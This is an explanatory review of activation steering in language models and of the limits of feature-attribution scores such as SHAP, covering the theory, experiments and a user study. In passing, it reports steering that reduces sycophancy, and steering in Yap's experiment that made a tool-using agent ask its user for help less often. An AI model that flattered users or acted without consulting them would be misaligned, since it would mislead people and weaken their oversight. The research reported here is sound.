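Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. The theorem supports this for small strengths and for loss on the training distribution, but a model's score on a narrower test can improve. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which subtracting a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, slightly improved a model's score on a truthfulness test.

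### Why the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, a very large steering strength puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds. Real language models behave differently because they normalise their activations, rescaling each list of numbers to a standard size before the next computation. Suppose two prompts have activations (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the steering direction is (1, 0), and normalisation rescales each list to length 1.

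| Strength | First prompt, normalised | Second prompt, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.949, 0.316) | (−0.447, 0.894) |
| 1 | (0.970, 0.243) | (0.000, 1.000) |
| 100 | (1.000, 0.010) | (1.000, 0.020) |

At a strength of 100, the two prompts are almost indistinguishable. Later layers add their own contributions, but each layer also reads normalised activations, so those contributions stay bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

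$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation and $W$ is the output layer's matrix of weights. For large negative strengths, $-v$ replaces $v$. Neither limit depends on the prompt. Because the logits stay finite, the probability can remain spread over many tokens, and the loss levels off instead of growing without end.

At very large strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the steered model's output, so a two-sided query compares the original output with two constants. Suppose a word's probability approaches 0.02 for large positive strengths and 0.01 for large negative ones. Steering in either direction then lowers the word's probability if it starts at 0.30 and raises it if it starts at 0.001. Two prompts with these starting probabilities would therefore give opposite answers.

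### Experiments on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, they used 500 texts written by another model, Gemma 3 12B, as if it were the concept. In most experiments, they contrasted these with 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt.

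The researchers took the eight most probable tokens at a strength of 200 and traced each one's probability at lower strengths. As strength increased, most of the probabilities rose to a peak and then fell, and a few rose throughout. With steering at a middle layer, these tokens usually matched the concept, such as "laughter" and "ecstatic" for joy. The curves kept this shape when the researchers resampled the texts, steered only the last token of the prompt, or used only ten texts of each kind. The eight most probable tokens at −200 showed the same two patterns as the strength became more negative, but none were related to the concept.

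These results support the predicted shape, but only for a selected group of tokens. A word like "rain" in the example, which peaks early and then almost vanishes, could not be among the eight most probable tokens at a strength of 200. The theory also predicts that tokens with extreme log-odds should dominate. In the experiments, they did so when steering was applied at the last layer, but not generally when it was applied at intermediate layers. Later layers can transform an intermediate layer's steering direction before it reaches the output.

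To measure a whole concept, the researchers generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each continuation expressed the concept, and a single related word was enough even if the text made no sense. The share of continuations that expressed the concept mostly followed a sigmoid, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this prediction as only partly confirmed, "more often true than false". The exceptions have several sources:

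- Steering at early layers gave more erratic curves, and the tokens that dominated were less often related to the concept.
- Llama 2 behaved less consistently than the other models.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than easier ones such as joy.
- At some strengths, punctuation became the most probable token, and the output degenerated before concept words took over.
- When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

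The last of these is a reversal caused by the measurement, not by the model or the steering. Most of the early rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count. They revised the instructions after seeing that the curve didn't fit the theory, so the corrected curve is weaker evidence for the theory, but the outputs they had read did contain related words that the judge had wrongly counted.

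As predicted, steering in either direction raised the loss on a million tokens of web text in every model, and the loss levelled off at large strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Braun's thesis examines why steering works better on some inputs than on others. It uses 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a particular behaviour. In one question, the model can choose 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. To get a steering vector for a behaviour, Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat after each of the two answers and averaged the difference between them over 250 questions.

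Tan and colleagues, whose work Braun builds on, found that a steering vector made the intended answer less likely on a substantial share of inputs. On those inputs, the answer could become steadily less likely as the vector's strength increases, without the effect ever reversing.

Part of the problem is that models favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". In the simplified model, steering changes the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" at the same rate for every prompt, so a vector that favours "A" helps when the intended answer is "A" and hurts when it is "B". A vector can favour the intended answer in both cases only if later layers respond to the question, and the simplified model has no such layers.

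Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average may represent few of them well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Changing the wording of the training prompts didn't solve this, as seven types of prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance.

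Both Tan and colleagues and Braun summarise a response by its slope over a fixed range of strengths, according to Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. A slope shows whether an input moves the wrong way on the whole, but it can hide a reversal. Here are two invented inputs, with the change in the logit difference between the intended answer and the other one:

| Input | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | Fitted slope |
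|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| Rise and fall | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For the second input, steering by 1 in either direction makes the intended answer less likely, but the fitted slope is the same as for the first input. Like the central difference, a slope fitted over a symmetrical range of strengths leaves out what the two changes have in common. Reporting this shared part too would reveal the reversal without any new runs.

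### Response patterns in a larger model

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, as it worked on 50 tasks in which it could use tools such as web search and ask the user for help. Yap looked for steering directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

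Such features are hard to test in both directions. In most of Yap's autoencoders, at most 64 of 16,384 features are active for any token, and the rest are exactly zero. A feature can't go below zero, so at least 99.6% of the features can't be lowered at a given token. Raising an inactive feature may also do nothing, because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest 64. For each of five traits, Yap instead trained a linear classifier on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in the model's own activations. This avoids both limits, because a researcher can add or subtract any multiple of that direction.

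However, Yap only added the vectors. The table gives the average number of actions the model took per task without asking the user. The brackets give the share of tasks in which it used no tool, not even asking the user.

| Strength | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
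| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | – | – |

Yap describes three patterns. With the autonomy and deference vectors, the effect grows and then collapses. With the tool-use vector, moderate strengths disrupt the model before a higher strength produces a new behaviour, in which 88% of the model's tool calls are web searches. With the vectors for persistence and risk-taking, the model stops asking for help but doesn't do much instead.

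The evidence for these shapes is thin because it comes from one model, 50 tasks and a handful of strengths. The drop from 2.10 to 1.92 for autonomy is well within the noise, so the only clear fall is the complete collapse at strength 5. The tool-use pattern also depends on which output is measured. The share of tasks without a tool call rises and then falls, but the average number of actions rises at every step.

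Adding any of the five vectors at a strength of 2 made the model ask the user less often, even the vector for deference, which should have made it ask more. The vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and Yap suggests that they all affect a single underlying tendency to act independently. Alternatively, any strong disturbance may make the model ask less. Subtracting the same vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then asked more, the direction would matter, but if it still asked less, the size of the disturbance would be the likelier cause.

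### Measuring where the response changes

Pinto compared how strongly the same steering affects models in ordinary chat and in multi-step tasks that use tools. A common summary is the ratio of the two effects at a single steering strength. In all five cases Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, so a researcher could report that tool use weakens or strengthens steering, depending on the strength tested.

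Pinto therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each response and compared the strengths at which the curves reached their midpoints. For example, the curve for Gemma 3 12B reached its midpoint in tool-using tasks at 62% of the strength required in chat. Changing the setting mainly shifted the curve along the strength axis, as changing the prompt does in the six-word example.

An S-shaped curve can't represent a rise followed by a fall. In Pinto's tool-using tasks, the response of OLMo 2 7B rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then dropped to −0.005 at 43, after the model's output had become incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downwards and put the midpoint at 37, where the output was already incoherent. Based on the fitted midpoints, the model seemed to need 20.4 more units of strength than in chat, but it needed 3.6 fewer when the comparison used the points where the measured responses first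 crossed one half. Pinto excluded the case from the study's conclusions.

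## What a positive importance score says about raising a feature

Many explanation tools give each feature of an input a single importance score, positive or negative, much as a fitted slope or midpoint reduces a response curve to one number. A positive score is sometimes meant to show that more of the feature would raise the output, and people often read it that way, but several of the most popular scores measure something else.

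### Contribution and direction

An importance score could answer any of these questions:

- Contribution: how much does the feature's present value add to the output, compared with a reference value?
- Slope: which way does the output move if the feature changes very slightly?
- Step: what happens if the feature changes by a stated amount?

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, measures contributions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Both methods are complete, meaning that an input's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the reference. If the model has only one feature, that feature's score is the whole difference, $f(x) - f(r)$, where $r$ is the reference value.

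The toy model, whose probability peaks at $x = 3$, gives a different answer to each question.

| Input | Reference | Contribution | Slope | Feature raised by 1 | Feature lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +0.762 | 0 | −0.150 | −0.150 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.612 | +0.393 | +0.150 | −0.612 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.612 | −0.393 | −0.612 | +0.150 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.150 | +0.393 | +0.150 | −0.612 |

At $x = 3$ the feature has a large positive score, yet moving it either way lowers the probability. The inputs 2 and 4 have equal probabilities, so their scores are equal whatever the reference, but raising the feature increases the probability at 2 and decreases it at 4. Changing only the reference, from 1 to 3, makes the score for $x = 2$ negative.

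No choice of reference is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common ones, including all zeros, the average of the data, random training cases and a blurred copy of an image. They want each study to report the reference it used.

A feature's contribution and the effect of raising it can have opposite signs, even when the response curve is a straight line. Suppose a loan model subtracts 0.1 from an applicant's score for every 1,000 dollars of debt, and the reference is a debt of 5,000 dollars. For an applicant who owes 2,000 dollars, the contribution of debt is $-0.1 \times (2 - 5) = +0.3$. The contribution is positive because the debt is below the reference, but more debt would still lower the applicant's score.

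Interactions between features cause a similar problem. Suppose a model's output is $x_1(0.6 - x_2)$, the reference is 0 for both features, and both are 1 in the input. Adding $x_1$ before $x_2$ changes the output by +0.6, and adding it after $x_2$ changes the output by −0.4. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average, +0.1. But $x_2$ is already 1 for this input, so raising $x_1$ above 1 lowers the output by 0.4 per unit.

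The directional reading is therefore safe only if the feature's value is above the reference, its curve is monotonic from the reference to the end of the proposed change, and the score does not mix in the feature's effects at other values of the remaining features. Under these conditions, a positive contribution means that the curve never falls over that range. Someone who can check these conditions has probably already run the model on the changed input and no longer needs the score to know the direction.

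### Scores designed to show a direction

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, start from the directional reading and look for scores that fit it. They define positive influence to mean that raising the feature makes the input's current label more likely for similar inputs. For a rejected loan applicant, a positive score for age means that being older makes rejection more likely.

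Their method uses only a set of labelled cases and never runs the classifier. They propose six axioms for such a score. Four are fairly mild: shifting all the data by the same amount must not change the scores, rotating the data must rotate the scores with it, changing the data slightly must change the scores only slightly, and swapping the two labels everywhere must leave the scores unchanged. A fifth requires the expected influence to be zero when the other cases have random labels.

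The remaining axiom, monotonicity, ties the score to the direction in which a feature changes. If somebody claims that a person's age led to a rejection, finding an older person who was also rejected must not weaken the claim, and finding an older person who was accepted must not strengthen it. The axiom makes sense only for features with a natural order, such as income or disease severity, and not for features such as profession.

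Sliwinski and colleagues prove that every score satisfying the axioms has the form

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \ne x} (y - x)\,\alpha(\|y - x\|)\,s(x, y)$$

where $y$ runs over the other cases, $s$ is +1 if $x$ and $y$ have the same label and −1 if they don't, and $\alpha$ is a weight that depends on the distance between them and is never negative. Cases with the same label pull the score towards themselves, and cases with the other label push it away.

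Suppose the toy model labels five cases, at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$, as positive when the probability is above 0.5. The cases at 2, 3 and 4 are then positive. With equal weights, the influence is +1 at $x = 2$, 0 at $x = 3$ and −1 at $x = 4$. These signs match the slopes and distinguish $x = 2$ from $x = 4$, which contributions can't do. The zero at $x = 3$ has the same weakness as a central difference, because the negative cases on the two sides cancel out.

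The result also depends on which cases are in the data. Adding one negative case at $x = 6$ changes the influence at $x = 2$ from +1 to −3, although a small increase from 2 still raises the probability. If the weight is one over the squared distance, so that nearby cases count for more, the influence is about +1.9 even with the extra case. Sliwinski and colleagues consider it natural to give distant cases less weight, but their axioms don't require it.

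The monotonicity axiom itself fits badly with reversals. An older rejected applicant always counts as evidence that greater age leads to rejection, even if the model accepts everyone whose age is in between. And since the method only compares different people, it can credit a feature that the classifier ignores. In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, the two features are always identical and the model uses only the first, but both would get the same influence. Sliwinski and colleagues accept this limit partly because querying a classifier can involve testing it on impossible cases, such as pregnant men.

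### What contributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models, contributions can be no better than random guessing as evidence of how the model behaves. The theorem has two conditions:

- The scoring method is complete, as defined above, and linear, which means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
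- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily qualify, but a class that contained only straight lines would not.

A user might apply some rule to the scores to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output nearby. The rule has one guaranteed success rate for models where the output rises and another for models where it doesn't. According to the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who ignores the scores and randomly answers "it rises" 70% of the time already reaches that limit, with rates of 70% and 30%.

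Two one-feature models show why. Model A is the toy model, and model B has the logit $z(x) = -5x^2 + 18x - 15$. Both have a logit of −2 at $x = 1$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so with a reference of 1, every complete method gives the input $x = 2$ a score of +0.612 in both models. Raising the feature to 3 increases the probability to 0.881 in model A but lowers it to 0.002 in model B. Any rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. The theorem needs a rich class of models because a linear logit through the same two points could only keep rising.

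The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that scores mislead people about most trained networks, which may be much smoother than the theorem allows for. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients also often did little better than guessing. The tasks they consider include finding spurious features and recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a better outcome. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they cover particular networks and tasks and don't give a general error rate.

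The proposed alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. One run at $x = 3$ distinguishes model A from model B. For a claim about a whole range, random tests give a known level of assurance. For example, if the claim is that no increase of up to 1 lowers the output, and it is false for at least 5% of that range, then 59 randomly chosen increases have a less than 5% chance of revealing no failure. The tests could still miss a much narrower dip, but the experimenter knows how wide a dip they are likely to catch, whereas a SHAP score comes with no such figure.

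### Later work on the same problem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem with its own impossibility result. It considers the failure of separate feature scores unsurprising for highly nonlinear models, and shows that they also fail for very simple functions when features act as a group. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. No pair of scores can add up correctly in all three cases. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead, and criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not clearly suggesting what to do next. This seems unfair, since they recommend direct queries.

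Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the doubts to other kinds of explanation. They start with all the functions a model might be, given its prediction for one input, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, using a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this standard, a slope is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

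This definition is strict. A slope of +0.393 still rules out every function that falls at that point, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know the effect of a tiny change.

Günther and colleagues prove that explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple or smooth enough, and in the toy model such knowledge turns a slope into a guarantee about a larger step. Its slope never falls by more than 0.84 per unit. Suppose a user knows this limit and the slope at $x = 2$. If $L$ is the limit and $m$ the slope, then

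$$f(x+s) - f(x) \ge ms - \frac{Ls^2}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is positive for any step shorter than $2m/L$, which is about 0.94 here. The user can then be sure that raising the feature by 0.9 increases the probability. (In fact any step shorter than 2 does, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst curve within the limit.) A developer could also report that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Without additions of this kind, Günther and colleagues find it hard to see how such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

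*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes a more relaxed view, arguing against what it calls "explainability perfectionism". The essay accepts many criticisms of SHAP and similar methods, but mostly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable defence of reading SHAP values as contributions. If a bank wants to know how an applicant's score came to differ from the average, SHAP gives one answer, with a stated reference, but the defence doesn't help someone who wants to know what to change.

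### Going further than the advice

A counterfactual explanation does give a specific change. In a common example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of 30,000 dollars and explains that it would have agreed at 45,000. This describes the effect of only that increase. It doesn't show that 60,000 would be at least as good, though the applicant may naturally assume so.

Suppose the toy model approves everyone with a probability of at least 0.5. It then approves values of $x$ from 1.59 to 4.41. An applicant at $x = 1$ needs to raise the feature by 0.59, and an increase of more than 3.41 leads to another refusal. A standard way of finding counterfactuals minimises

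$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ is the distance from the original input and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The formula rewards a short distance, so it tends to return a point near the closer edge of the approved range. Nothing in it depends on the output beyond $x'$.

Applicants aiming for a value near the edge also risk falling slightly short, which gives them a reason to aim higher than they were told. A developer can make such advice safer by testing values on both sides of the recommended one and reporting the whole range that works. A limit on how fast the output can change also helps, and Günther and colleagues show that counterfactuals become informative under such a limit. The toy model's probability never changes by more than 0.75 per unit, so if the advice is to reach $x = 2$, where the probability is 0.231 above the threshold,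 approval is certain for any value within 0.3 of that.

Even in a logistic regression, a user following advice about confidence can change a feature too much. Le and colleagues imagine a model that predicts an employee will leave, with a confidence score of 70%. Raising the employee's daily rate of pay from 300 to 400 reduces the score to 40%. Their score is the gap between the two class probabilities, so the probability of leaving falls from 0.85 to 0.70. If the logit is linear in the daily rate, confidence falls to zero at about 496, where the prediction changes, and is back to 70% at 691, now for the prediction that the employee will stay. Their method never suggests a rate beyond 496, but a user who concludes that higher pay means lower confidence could raise the rate past that point.

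With some reversals, two nearly identical applicants should change the feature in opposite directions. If a model approves only values below −1 or above 1, an applicant at 0.01 should raise the feature and one at −0.01 should lower it, because each is slightly closer to the threshold in that direction.

### What people learn from examples and curves

Le and colleagues tested whether explanations like these help people predict a model's confidence. They ran two studies, each with 90 American participants recruited through Amazon's crowd-working service. One study used a logistic regression that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other used a logistic regression that predicts whether an employee will leave.

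Each study had three groups of 30. The control group got no explanation. Another group saw a table of examples like the earlier one about the service worker, with one or more features changed. The last group saw a curve of confidence against a single feature, the confidence version of an individual conditional expectation curve. (For a feature made of categories, such as occupation, it showed the confidence for each category.)

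Participants answered ten questions. Each question described three people with the same predicted class and asked which prediction had the highest confidence. Participants gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and scored 0 for choosing "I don't have enough information to decide".

An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), reports the size of each difference, where zero means no difference between the groups.

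| Comparison of scores on the ten questions | Income study | Employee study |
|---|---|---|
| Example table against no explanation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Curve against no explanation | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Curve against example table | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

Both kinds of explanation clearly helped, and participants also trusted the model more with either kind than with none. In the income study, they trusted the model more with curves than with tables and were more satisfied with the curves, but in the employee study neither measure differed significantly. The researchers chose groups of 30 to detect the fairly large effect of having an explanation at all, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage for curves.

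Le and colleagues asked participants to explain each choice in writing and sorted 1,112 of their replies by the reasoning used. In the employee study, some categories had numbers as labels, and many people assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. In one question, about job level, confidence was highest at level 2. A participant with the example table wrote that people at higher job levels had higher confidence ratings, while a participant with the curve correctly picked out level 2.

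This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors on category questions in the table group and 21 of the 27 in the curve group. It didn't occur in the income study, where the categories had names. People apparently expected a steady trend because the categories were numbered, and seeing the curve only partly corrected this expectation.

People made other mistakes on continuous features, where confidence did follow a steady trend in the questions. One participant noticed that the example with a daily rate of 400 had the highest confidence of leaving. Asked to choose between rates of 200, 201 and 247, the participant picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although lower pay made the model more confident. Seven of the 11 errors on continuous features in that participant's group came from matching examples like this, and none did in the curve group. But in the employee study, people read a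 trend backwards 14 times with curves and 4 times with tables.

The scores probably overstate how well participants understood the models. For questions about categories, about 90% or more of the correct answers came from finding the matching example or point in the explanation, which doesn't require understanding the general pattern. Each continuous feature had a linear effect on the logit, so neither study tested whether people would notice if a model had learned an effect that peaks.

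When a question used a value outside the range shown, some participants refused to extend the trend. Across the two studies, this happened 15 times with curves and 3 times with tables. Le and colleagues treat it as a problem with the display and recommend showing every value people will need. Extending the trend would have given the right answer for these logistic regressions, but participants couldn't know that the curve didn't turn just beyond the edge of the graph.
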